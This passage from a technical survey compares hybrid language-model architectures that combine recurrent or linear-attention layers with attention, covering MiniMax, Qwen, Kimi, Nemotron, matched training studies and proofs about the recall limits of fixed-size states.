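His main concern was quality. MiniMax's first hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of its time, including MMLU for general knowledge and LongBench for long texts. But at a larger scale, the team found clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts or steps to reach an answer. They built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. They still didn't know whether these tests would predict performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that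 nobody had tested for. Finding out would have taken a lot of computation, because real differences are much harder to tell from noise on harder tasks.

Neither Sun nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax's technical report of May 2026, gives a number for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size. The claim that a deficit existed is fairly credible, because MiniMax was admitting a fault in its own earlier flagship.

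Sun's other reasons concern software. Linear attention was far more sensitive to low numerical precision than full attention, and MiniMax had run into serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning. One likely cause is that software rounds a cached key once, when storing it, but may round a recurrent state at every update, so errors build up.

He also named prefix caching, which lets a server process text shared by the start of many requests once and reuse the result. The first thousand entries of a KV cache are a valid cache for the first thousand tokens, so the server can cut the cache wherever two requests diverge. It can't cut a recurrent state this way, so it needs a copy saved at or before that point. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that prefix caching is especially valuable for coding agents, because many of their rollouts start from the same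 repository and tool history.

Speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, raises a similar difficulty. If the model rejects some of the tokens, the software can delete their cache entries, but a recurrent state already includes them. The software then has to restore an earlier copy of the state or recompute it. Sun thought all of these problems were solvable, and Raschka treats them as constraints of current implementations.

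VentureBeat reported that both linear and windowed attention had shown severe reasoning deficits in MiniMax's experiments. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, however, gives numbers for only one of these, sliding-window attention. MiniMax replaced some of the full-attention layers with sliding-window layers and continued pre-training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table shows some of the results. The last three rows come from models that MiniMax had also fine-tuned on example answers.

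| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Extracting common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Extracting common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from English with reference material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, telecoms (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

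The large losses are mostly on long texts. Below 32,000 tokens the differences were small and went both ways.

These results are weak evidence about recurrent layers, because a sliding window discards older tokens completely, while a recurrent layer may keep some trace of them. The order of training may also have mattered, since according to Sun, the heads that find and copy earlier text form early in pre-training, and later training could hardly adjust them. Xiaomi had better results with windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes windowed hybrids that matched or beat full attention once they had a learned attention sink, which lets a head give little or no weight to any token. Sun had written that MiniMax's problem was unrelated to attention sinks, so the two companies' findings are hard to reconcile.

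MiniMax abandoned full attention again after eight months. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. The company said it made the change to support agents (MiniMax). Li explains that an agent's context keeps growing as it collects web pages, code, tool output and error messages, and that it can't safely discard any of them. M2 accepted up to 192,000 tokens, and MiniMax wanted a million.

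Each of the new layers described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the cache into blocks of 128 tokens. It compares a search query from the current token with a search key from every earlier token, and gives each block the score of its best-matching token. It then selects 16 blocks, always including the current one, and computes ordinary softmax attention over their tokens, at most 2,048. It selects blocks separately for each group of heads that shares keys and values.

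A 109-billion-parameter model trained with this method on 3 trillion tokens performed about as well as one with full attention. At a context length of a million tokens, it needed 28.4 times less attention arithmetic per token and decoded 7.6 times faster.

M3 still stores an uncompressed key and value for every token, so its cache is no smaller than with full attention. Lai and colleagues preferred sparse softmax attention partly because it could reuse existing software and hardware. The open-source serving project vLLM supported M3 from its release with prefix caching and speculative decoding, two of the features that Sun had found missing for linear attention.

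After MiniMax changed course, the Chinese company Ant Group released Ling 2.5, a trillion-parameter model with seven lightning attention layers for every attention layer, the same ratio MiniMax had given up. Ant Group reports 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2, a model of similar size, on texts of 32,000 tokens. Raschka cautions that this comparison is between two complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lightning attention.

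### Qwen and Kimi

Alibaba moved towards recurrent layers in the same months that MiniMax moved away from them. Its earlier Qwen models had attention in every layer. In September 2025, Qwen3-Next introduced a design with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and five months later Qwen3.5 brought it into the main model line. Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 kept this design, including in the largest version of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Tan and colleagues, also at Alibaba, justify such mixes by saying that the two kinds of layer have complementary strengths.

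Moonshot AI also began the change with a small model. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, still had latent attention in every layer. In October, Moonshot released Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters, after comparing the design with full attention in matched training runs. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) describes K3 as essentially a production version of Kimi Linear, nearly 60 times larger.

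In its announcement on the Kimi blog, Moonshot presents Kimi Delta Attention as a way to improve the flow of information across long sequences. It credits the new structure, along with better data and training recipes, with a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2. Raschka sees K3 as part of a general trend towards cheaper inference. Both explanations may be right, but the 2.5-fold gain combines too many changes to show what the recurrent layers contributed.

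Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and described it on the Kimi blog as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". Post-training normally adjusts the weights of an existing network and leaves its layers in place, so K3.1 Pro almost certainly still has 69 recurrent and 24 attention layers.

### Nemotron, Granite and Falcon-H1

Nvidia and IBM built their hybrids on Mamba, which Nvidia has used since Nemotron-H in April 2025. Raschka counts 52 layers in Nemotron 3 Nano, of which 23 process each token separately and 29 move information between tokens. Of those 29, 23 are recurrent. The proportion is higher in Nemotron 3 Super, which has 40 recurrent Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers.

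IBM's Granite 4.0 went further, with nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* puts the memory saving on long contexts at over 70%. IBM doesn't seem to have kept this design throughout the series, since Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists Granite 4.1 30B among the models with ordinary attention but not among those with Mamba layers.

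Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, combines attention heads and SSM heads in every layer, so every layer keeps a KV cache, though for fewer heads than in an ordinary transformer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, about a third of the heads use attention, according to Tan and colleagues.

### Recurrent layers with sparse attention

In most 2025 hybrids, the remaining attention layers used full attention. On long texts, those layers account for nearly all the memory traffic, so making them sparse was an obvious next step. MiniCPM-SALA, released in February 2026, uses sparse attention in those layers, with three lightning attention layers for every sparse one.

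Two larger models followed in August. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps Qwen's ratio of three to one, but its attention layers use compressed search keys to choose small blocks of text and then read the original keys and values in those blocks. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash combines methods from two competitors, with 34 layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 11 layers of a sparse attention based on DeepSeek's. Li takes this as a sign that attention methods are becoming interchangeable and that a company's choice of method no longer defines its technical approach.

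Both companies used the combination in a cheaper "Flash" model but not in their flagship. The full-size GLM-5.3 has sparse attention throughout and no recurrent layers, and the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 pairs its recurrent layers with full attention. This could be a cautious trial of a new design or a lasting division between fast models and strong ones.

The sparse layers' selections help researchers trace information because they show exactly which entries a layer could read at a given step. All other entries had a weight of zero. However, only about a quarter of the layers make such selections, and in the rest researchers have only the recurrent state.

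### DeepSeek and others without recurrent layers

DeepSeek is the main example of a laboratory that kept its cache entries and reduced the resources they require. Tan and colleagues' inventory of model releases lists five from DeepSeek, from V2 in May 2024 to V4.1-Flash in September 2026, and none has recurrent layers. These models compress, merge or share cache entries and, from V3.2 onwards, also use sparse reading.

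Competitors, including some that also use recurrent layers, have adopted much of this work. Kimi K3's 24 attention layers use the latent compression that DeepSeek introduced with V2. Other laboratories avoid recurrent states in different ways. Google's Gemma 4, Xiaomi's MiMo models and StepFun's Step models mix sliding windows with full attention, while Mistral Medium 3.5 uses full attention in every layer.

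### How common recurrent layers are

Tan and colleagues' inventory covers 59 releases from 14 model families up to 22 September 2026. They took the layer types mainly from official papers, model cards and configuration files, and grouped models that came out together with the same attention design. They chose the families themselves and did not aim for a complete list; Granite, Falcon and Ling, for example, are missing. They also did not weight the models by use.

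They classify 58 of the releases and count 26 as hybrids, but their definition includes models that mix full attention with sliding windows. Counting only models with recurrent layers gives a different trend:

| Year | Releases classified | Hybrids of any kind | With recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 2026 (to 22 September) | 27 | 17 | 9 |

The share of hybrids rose from 50% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, while the share with recurrent layers fell from 38% to 33%. That small fall depends on how M2 is dated. Tan and colleagues place it in May 2026, when its technical report appeared, but *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) notes that MiniMax was already defending the model's design in October 2025. If M2 is counted in 2025, the share with recurrent layers is 35% in both years. Recurrent layers therefore spread quickly between 2024 and 2025 and then levelled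 off, and the later growth in hybrids came from windowed and sparse attention.

The 2026 figure also depends heavily on one company, since six of the nine releases are Qwen models. Of the 14 families, six have used recurrent layers at least once: MiniMax, Qwen, Nemotron, Kimi, GLM and MiniCPM. MiniMax has since stopped, and the latest MiniCPM release in the inventory uses full attention in every layer.

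Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* had 101 entries in early September 2026. Fifteen had linear attention layers such as Gated DeltaNet and seven had Mamba or similar layers, together 22% of the entries. Only one of these, xLSTM 7B, had no attention at all. The gallery counts individual models, so one family can appear many times, and it reaches back to GPT-2 from 2019, which lowers the share. New hybrids have continued to appear, and the gallery now includes a small model from 19 November 2026 with 29 Mamba-3 layers and 7 attention layers.

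Recurrent layers are more common among the strongest open models. Tan and colleagues also examined 11 leading ones from a 22 September 2026 ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Five had recurrent layers, including the two largest, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. All 11 had attention layers that could retrieve individual entries. Tan and colleagues stress that the ranking doesn't show that recurrent layers make a model better.

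These counts also don't explain why laboratories chose recurrent layers. The companies' own explanations help, but most come from launch announcements, and a company usually has several reasons for choosing the same design. Full attention would have missed the memory target for MiniMax-01, but the model's lead designer had also spent years on linear attention and wanted to see it work at scale. The release doesn't show which mattered more. The decision to drop linear attention for M2 is better documented than most decisions to adopt it, because Sun described the failed experiments as well as the conclusion.

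### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the layer layouts of their flagship models, so neither count includes them. Raschka's gallery includes only GPT-2 and the open-weight GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, only Gemma models from Google, and nothing from Anthropic. GPT-OSS and most of the Gemma models mix sliding-window layers with full attention and have no recurrent layers. This is weak evidence about the companies' flagships, because a company can use a different design for its closed models. Google researchers have also worked on recurrent designs, including Google DeepMind's Griffin (2024), which has about two recurrent blocks for every block of local attention. That doesn't show whether any Gemini model uses recurrent blocks.

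A closed model's context length doesn't settle the question either, since open models reach a million tokens both with and without recurrent layers.

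## Models trained side by side: what a fixed-size state gains and loses

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to isolate the effect of recurrent layers. Researchers can isolate it better by training two or more models on the same data with the same recipe and changing only the layers that move information between tokens. These matched runs are expensive, so researchers usually use fairly small models and train each design only once or a few times.

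### Recall at 1.3 billion parameters

In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of two sizes, the larger with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. They combined six kinds of recurrent layer with full attention in different ratios, then measured recall with RULER, a set of synthetic tests of finding, tracking or counting items in a long text. The average score was 35.6% for a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model, 42.3% for a transformer, and 43.6% for a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer.

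The table shows how recall changed with the ratio for four kinds of layer. DeltaNet uses the delta rule without decay. Gated linear attention (GLA) has a separate decay for each key component but no erasing step. In HGRN-2, each component takes in new content only to the extent that it forgets the old.

| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Gated DeltaNet | DeltaNet | HGRN-2 | GLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
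| No attention layers | 35.6 | 32.0 | 20.3 | 14.4 |
| 24 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| 12 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| 6 | 42.5 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 33.2 |

Scores on ordinary language tests hardly changed, staying between 47.2% and 48.0% at every ratio when averaged over all layer types and both model sizes. Wang and colleagues recommend Gated DeltaNet or HGRN-2, with three to six recurrent layers per attention layer. HGRN-2 had poor recall on its own but made one of the best hybrids, so a layer's performance on its own is a poor guide to its performance in a hybrid.

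The exact ratios deserve less confidence. DeltaNet scored 6.5 points higher with 24 recurrent layers per attention layer than with 12, despite having about half as much attention, so differences of several points may be chance. The paper describes recall as nearly doubling between ratios of 24 and 3, but the average over these four layers rises only from 33.8% to 39.7%. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid's small lead over the transformer depended heavily on tests with a single planted item, where it scored 87.5% against the transformer's 55.9%. It did worse than the transformer at answering questions about a passage (30.0% against 41.2%) and at picking the right item among similar ones (29.3% against 33.2%).

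Newer recurrent layers do better. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared Gated DeltaNet-2 with variants of Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention at the same model size and token count, and found that Gated DeltaNet-2 had the best overall results on language and retrieval.

### Kimi Linear and its all-attention twin

Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi Linear against a twin that used latent attention in every layer. Both models had 48 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were active for each token, and both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A third model was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in place of Kimi Delta Attention. Zhang and colleagues give these scores for a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test and for RULER:

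| Test | All attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 4,000 tokens | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |

The Kimi Linear paper also reports that the model outperformed the full-attention model trained alongside it in reinforcement learning. This comparison is the best evidence that a hybrid can match full attention at a useful size, although it comes from the company that designed the layer.

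The Gated DeltaNet hybrid came within a point of the all-attention model on both tests, so recurrent layers alone don't explain Kimi Linear's lead. Kimi Linear's finer decay probably helped. Its attention layers also have no position encoding, because the recurrent layers already encode word order. A version of Kimi Linear that kept the encoding did about as well on short texts but worse on long ones, so some of the gain on RULER may come from leaving it out.

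Moonshot chose the ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer by comparing much smaller models, trained with equal amounts of computation, on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The all-attention model scored 5.77, and hybrids with one, three, seven and fifteen recurrent layers per attention layer scored 5.66, 5.65, 5.70 and 5.82. The one-to-one and three-to-one hybrids were practically tied, but the three-to-one hybrid needs less memory.

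### An open comparison at 7 billion parameters

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size from the Allen Institute for AI. They published weights, training code and logs, so outsiders can check the comparison. Three of every four layers in the hybrid are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. In Olmo 3, those layers use sliding windows of 4,096 tokens, so the experiment measures the advantage of recurrent layers over sliding windows and can't show how recurrent layers compare with full attention.

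The hybrid reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens. At the end of pretraining, it led by about 3.5 points on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but trailed by 2.5 points on code and 1.7 on general question answering. It led in all five areas after the next training stage, but that stage also changed the data filtering and batch size, so the pretraining scores are cleaner evidence.

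Both models were then trained on long texts. The table shows RULER scores for Olmo 3 and two versions of the hybrid, one using Olmo 3's method of extending the context and one using a newer method.

| Text length | Olmo 3 | Hybrid, same method | Hybrid, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

The headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens comes from the newer method. With the same method the gain is 6.0 points.

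The hybrid was less successful at long reasoning. After fine-tuning on nearly the same worked examples, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (55.2 against 57.6). After two more stages of fine-tuning, aimed at direct answers and user preferences, it scored 10.2 against Olmo 3's 20.4. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training examples suited Olmo 3 better. Numerical errors may also have contributed, since the hybrid's scores fell steeply unless they switched off a software optimization or stored the recurrent state at higher precision. The deficit may therefore come more from the training recipe and the software than from the architecture.

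The safer software setting, which turns the optimization off, also reduced the savings. For a reinforcement learning run with contexts of 32,000 tokens, generating the rollouts would take an estimated 73,800 GPU-hours with Olmo 3, 44,200 with the hybrid, and 58,900 with the hybrid in the safer setting.

### Tracking a changing state

Recurrent layers also helped small models keep track of changing variables. Merrill and colleagues trained models to predict the results of short programs. In one task, the program changed some variables many times, and the model had to give a final value. The recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect as the number of changes grew, while the matching transformer's accuracy fell rapidly. In another task, the model had to look up one entry in a long list. The transformer and the hybrid did well, but the recurrent model's accuracy fell to 83% with 64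 entries and 68% with 128. A third task combined the two, with variables that pointed to entries in a list, and only the hybrid stayed nearly perfect.

This success depended on a change Merrill and colleagues made to the delta rule. They doubled the erasing strength, which changes the factor I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ to I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ. The update then multiplies content stored under the current key by 1 − 2βₜ. This multiplier can be as low as −1, so the update can reverse the sign of old content as well as shrink it. Without this change, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version of the combined task was 57%.

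Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear don't use the doubled strength, so they may not have the same ability. Doubling the strength also made almost no difference to performance on ordinary language. Hybrids with a billion parameters scored 0.669 bits per byte with it and 0.667 without it (lower is better). Better state tracking is therefore a doubtful explanation for Olmo Hybrid's general gains.

### Why average scores can match

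Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a large recall gap between models with nearly equal benchmark scores. He trained transformers and purely recurrent models of up to 8 billion parameters, most on a trillion tokens. One of the largest recurrent models averaged 67.9 on 13 standard tests, and a transformer trained at the same learning rate averaged 67.1. The recurrent model used a modified Gated DeltaNet, unrelated to Nvidia's Gated DeltaNet-2. Both models had extra filters that mix each token with the three before it.

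He then scattered five statements of people's birth years through unrelated Wikipedia text and asked for the first person's birth year. Without the Wikipedia text, every model answered at least 99.1% of the questions correctly. With 2,000 tokens of it, the transformer answered 98.2% correctly and the recurrent model 68.2%. With 4,000 tokens, the best transformer of this size answered 94.6% correctly and the best recurrent model 50.2%.

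The standard tests don't reveal this gap because they mostly measure knowledge and common sense, which a model can store in its weights during training. The tests require little recall from the prompt, and recurrent layers store knowledge well.

Average loss hides the gap for a different reason. If one token in 200 is predictable only from something far back in the text, and a recurrent model's loss on those tokens is 1.0 higher than a transformer's, its average loss rises by only 0.005. An improvement of 0.006 on all the other tokens would more than offset this. In Allen-Zhu's runs, every recurrent model with 8 billion parameters predicted Wikipedia text better than the plain transformer but was worse at recalling birth years.

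Even a recall test can be too easy to tell models apart. A common one hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in other text, where it stands out. All of Allen-Zhu's models scored at least 99.4% on this test with 500 tokens of text. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* reports that hybrids with 340 million parameters could recall only when their attention layers were in certain positions, while their standard language scores stayed about the same regardless of position.

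A test can also be too hard to separate two designs, since equal scores near chance don't show that they reason equally well. Allen-Zhu gave models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year without letting them write out their reasoning. Nearly every model scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background text. MiniMax similarly found its hybrid's weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning only at a larger scale.

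These runs also cast doubt on the ranking of recurrent layers. GLA had far worse recall than Gated DeltaNet in Wang and colleagues' purely recurrent models, but when Allen-Zhu gave both designs equally large states and the same extra filters, neither was consistently better. With 2,000 tokens of background, his Gated DeltaNet models scored 47.9%, 54.9% and 68.2% at the three model sizes, and his GLA models scored 48.3%, 71.4% and 66.6%. Some of the advantage attributed to the delta rule in smaller studies may come from better mixing of neighbouring tokens.

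### Attention amnesia

A hybrid with good recall can lose it in later training. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four hybrids on chains of thought, which are worked solutions with every reasoning step written out. Developers had made these hybrids by distillation, converting most of a trained transformer's attention layers into recurrent ones. The table shows accuracy at finding an item hidden in 256,000 tokens, using the hardest of three versions of the test, and at solving MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The repair is described below.

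| Model | Recall: before | After fine-tuning | After repair | Mathematics: before | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B | 23.4 | 10.6 | 30.2 | 4.7 | 34.4 | 33.7 |
| HypeNet-5B | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 | 4.7 | 49.3 | 48.7 |
| HypeNet-9B | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 | 17.6 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 40.6 | 27.8 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 49.0 |

HypeNet-9B had the largest loss, falling from 67.2% to 9.4% on the middle version of the test. On the easiest version, all four models stayed above 98%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions caused no such loss in the two models tested, and HypeNet-9B's score on the hardest version rose from 52.0% to 86.8%.

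Zhou and colleagues trace the damage to the remaining attention layers. If eₜₛ is the score between a query at position t and a key at position s, the training signal for that score is

∂L/∂eₜₛ = wₜₛ Gₜ·(vₛ − oₜ)

Here w, v and o are the attention weights, values and outputs as before, L is the loss, and Gₜ is its gradient with respect to oₜ. They prove that if each reasoning step depends only on the previous one, and some technical assumptions hold, the expected size of the signal is at most C·exp(−τ/W), where τ is the distance between the two tokens and C and W are constants. Fine-tuning therefore adjusts the query and key matrices almost entirely for nearby tokens, but the model uses the same matrices to find distant ones.

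The repair, QK-Restore, copies the query and key matrices from before fine-tuning back into the attention layers, changes nothing else, and needs no further training. Its success is stronger evidence for the proposed cause than the proof, which relies on a simplified picture of reasoning and gives only an upper limit. In HypeNet-2B, on the middle version of the test with 128,000 tokens, fine-tuning lowered recall from 88.0% to 48.4%, and the repair raised it to 83.2%. Restoring the value matrices instead lowered recall further, to 36.6%.

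The repair sometimes lowers scores. On the same version with 256,000 tokens, Jet-Nemotron's fell from 11.6% to 7.6%. HypeNet-5B's recall on the hardest version had risen to 91.4% after fine-tuning on a second set of reasoning examples, but the repair cut it to 79.4%.

The main experiments include no ordinary transformer with the same fine-tuning, so they can't show that hybrids are more vulnerable. That is plausible, since a hybrid has fewer attention layers to fall back on. But the models tested were all distilled, and hybrids trained from scratch, such as Kimi K3, may behave differently.

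### Larger models and the cause of a score

Merrill and colleagues used smaller runs, with 60 million to a billion parameters, to estimate how the hybrid's advantage would change with scale. They fitted the loss of each design to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The hybrid can therefore shrink the last term to a given size with (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22), or about 57%, of the transformer's tokens.

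Using a version of the fit with free exponents, they project that a transformer with 70 billion parameters would need 1.9 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss, but this is a long extrapolation. For a training run of 10²² operations, they predict that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. We could infer little about recall even from an accurate forecast of average loss.

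Recall gaps may also narrow with more training. According to the abstract of *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, the choice of efficient layer mainly affects how fast long-context ability emerges, and different hybrids eventually converge. Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that purely recurrent models would recall reliably within 4,000 tokens with ten times as much training. Even the largest model in these comparisons, Kimi Linear, is far smaller than Kimi K3, so the comparisons don't show how a model of K3's size behaves.

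A score also doesn't show why a model failed. A recurrent model that gives the wrong birth year may never have stored the right one, may have overwritten it, or may still hold it but fail to retrieve it. Allen-Zhu considers a lack of space unlikely in his test, because each recurrent layer of his largest models holds about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. He thinks the models are slow to learn which details to keep, because the question comes only after the text. A transformer doesn't have to learn this, since its cache keeps every token.

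## What is proved about the limits of a fixed-size state

Proofs can partly explain why a recurrent model fails to recall something, because a state of a given size has to lose certain information no matter how well the model is trained.

### The counting bound

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, worked out how large a state a model needs for copying. The model reads n tokens and then a copy marker, after which it has to write out the same n tokens. Their proof covers every model that keeps a state of fixed size, updates it with each token and computes each output from it, however many weights the model has and however complicated the update is.

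A state of B bits can take at most 2^B different values. Once the model has read the marker, its whole answer follows from its current state, provided it always picks its most likely token. The state determines the first output token, the state and that token determine the next state, and so on. The model can therefore give at most 2^B different answers. But a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different texts of length n, and each needs its own answer. A model that copies all of them must satisfy

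Vⁿ ≤ 2^B, or n·log₂V ≤ B

For longer texts, the model can copy at most 2^B of the Vⁿ possibilities, so its accuracy on random text is at most 2^B/Vⁿ. With ten bits, for example, a model can copy every ten-letter string from a two-letter alphabet, but at most half of the 11-letter strings and one in 1,024 of the 20-letter strings. Ordinary language is more predictable than random letters, so a state may hold a longer passage of it.

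Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, so a random token carries log₂ 163,840 ≈ 17.32 bits. The table applies the bound to K3's recurrent matrices at 16 bits per number.

| Memory | Bits | Longest random text it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| One head (128 × 128 numbers) | 262,144 | about 15,100 tokens |
| One layer (96 heads) | 25,165,824 | about 1.45 million tokens |
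| All 69 recurrent layers | 1,736,441,856 | about 100 million tokens |

At 32 bits per number, which SGLang uses, these lengths double. The longest text K3 accepts, 1,048,576 tokens, carries about 18 million bits, or 1% of what the recurrent layers could hold. K3 also has attention layers, whose cache grows with the text, so no fixed limit applies to the model as a whole. But the recurrent layers alone would have room for any text K3 accepts, so the counting bound can't explain why a model fails to recall something from a few thousand tokens earlier.

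### How a transformer copies

Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a transformer with two attention layers that copies long random texts. At each position, the first layer collects the m preceding tokens using heads that average over the latest t tokens, for different values of t. Multiplying each average by its number of tokens gives a sum, and subtracting the sum of the latest t tokens from the sum of the latest t + 1 leaves only the token t places back.

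Each position then has the m preceding tokens as its key and its own token as its value. While the model writes the copy, the query is the m tokens it has just written. The second layer finds the position whose key matches the query and outputs that position's token. Extra position markers handle the first few tokens.

This method can fail only if the same run of m tokens occurs twice. In a random text of n tokens, the probability of this is below n²/V^m. With K3's vocabulary and maximum length, it is below 1 in 4,000 when m is 3. The vectors inside such a transformer need to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. The cache still needs an entry for every token, so the transformer meets the counting argument's requirement by using more memory as the text gets longer.

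### How many associations a head can keep apart

A linear-attention head can't use all its bits freely, because it reads its state only by multiplying it by a query. This gives a much tighter limit than the counting bound. Suppose a head with 128-dimensional keys returns exactly the right value for each of 128 keys, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Any further key must be a weighted sum of those 128:

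k = Σᵢ cᵢkᵢ, so Sᵀk = Σᵢ cᵢSᵀkᵢ = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ

The earlier associations already determine what the new key returns. A K3 head can therefore hold at most 128 arbitrary associations without interference. This is why the layer in the earlier example with two-component keys couldn't store 10 under the third key without changing what the first two returned.

The limit holds for every update rule that produces such a matrix. *ATLAS* (2025) relates capacity to the number of independent directions among the keys, which can't exceed their dimension. Schlag and colleagues pointed out that for the plain sum the keys must be perpendicular, which is a stricter condition. Decay and the delta rule make better use of the matrix, but *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) notes that only a larger state can raise the limit.

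Recall degrades gradually as associations are added, without a sudden collapse at the 129th in a 128-dimensional head. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates that when the state is a plain sum of key-value pairs, the ratio of noise to signal is roughly the number of stored pairs divided by the key dimension. For a 128-dimensional head, that ratio is about 0.5 with 64 pairs and 10 with 1,280.

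A noisy answer may still be good enough to pick out the right token. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) required only that the right value score higher than every other stored value. For random keys and values, they proved that a d-by-d matrix can achieve this for n pairs when d² is above 2n ln n, and can't when it is below. With d = 128, the threshold is about 1,160 pairs. They also proved that the plain sum is sufficient when d² is above 8n ln n, or up to about 350 pairs for the same d. These formulas are exact only for very large d. The 1,160 figure also assumes that the matrix is chosen using all the pairs at once, whereas a recurrent layer receives them one at a time.

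The five birth years in Allen-Zhu's test are far below any of these limits, but the background text could also write to every head and interfere with the stored years.

### Recall when the question comes last

Copying is an unusual task, but a model may need almost as much memory to answer a single question about a text as to copy it. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) introduced a test called multi-query associative recall, which gives a model a list of key-value pairs followed by several keys to look up. They had found that tokens requiring this kind of recall made up only 6.4% of a large text collection but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention models and an older family of attention-free models.

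*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves that to solve this task, any recurrent model needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. The proof assumes that the numbers in the state are bounded, since a number of unlimited size could encode a whole text.

In the argument, Alice has a list of N yes-or-no answers, and Bob has the number of one question, which Alice doesn't know. She may send him one message, from which he has to work out the answer. Her message must contain on the order of N bits, because she has to prepare for every question. If a recurrent model could solve the recall task with a smaller state, Alice could run it on her list and send Bob the state. Bob could then continue the run with his question and get the answer from a message shorter than the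 minimum, so the model's state must also contain on the order of N bits.

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) uses a similar argument to derive an explicit bound. For an input of N items, half labelled and half queries, a state of m numbers with p bits each must satisfy m ≥ N/(2p). Like the counting bound, this allows a single K3 head to store hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no labels, so it explains failures on short texts no better.

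Much of the difficulty comes from putting the query last. If the query comes first, the model only has to remember it and wait for the matching entry. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on both orders with strings of up to 30 tokens. On longer strings, Mamba did poorly when the query came last but perfectly when it came first.

### Several lookups in a row

Proofs about hybrids use tasks in which one lookup depends on another, such as finding the birthplace of someone's father. In two-function composition, the text lists the values of a function f₁ for the numbers 1 to n, then those of f₂, then a number x. The model must output f₁(f₂(x)) without first writing down f₂(x).

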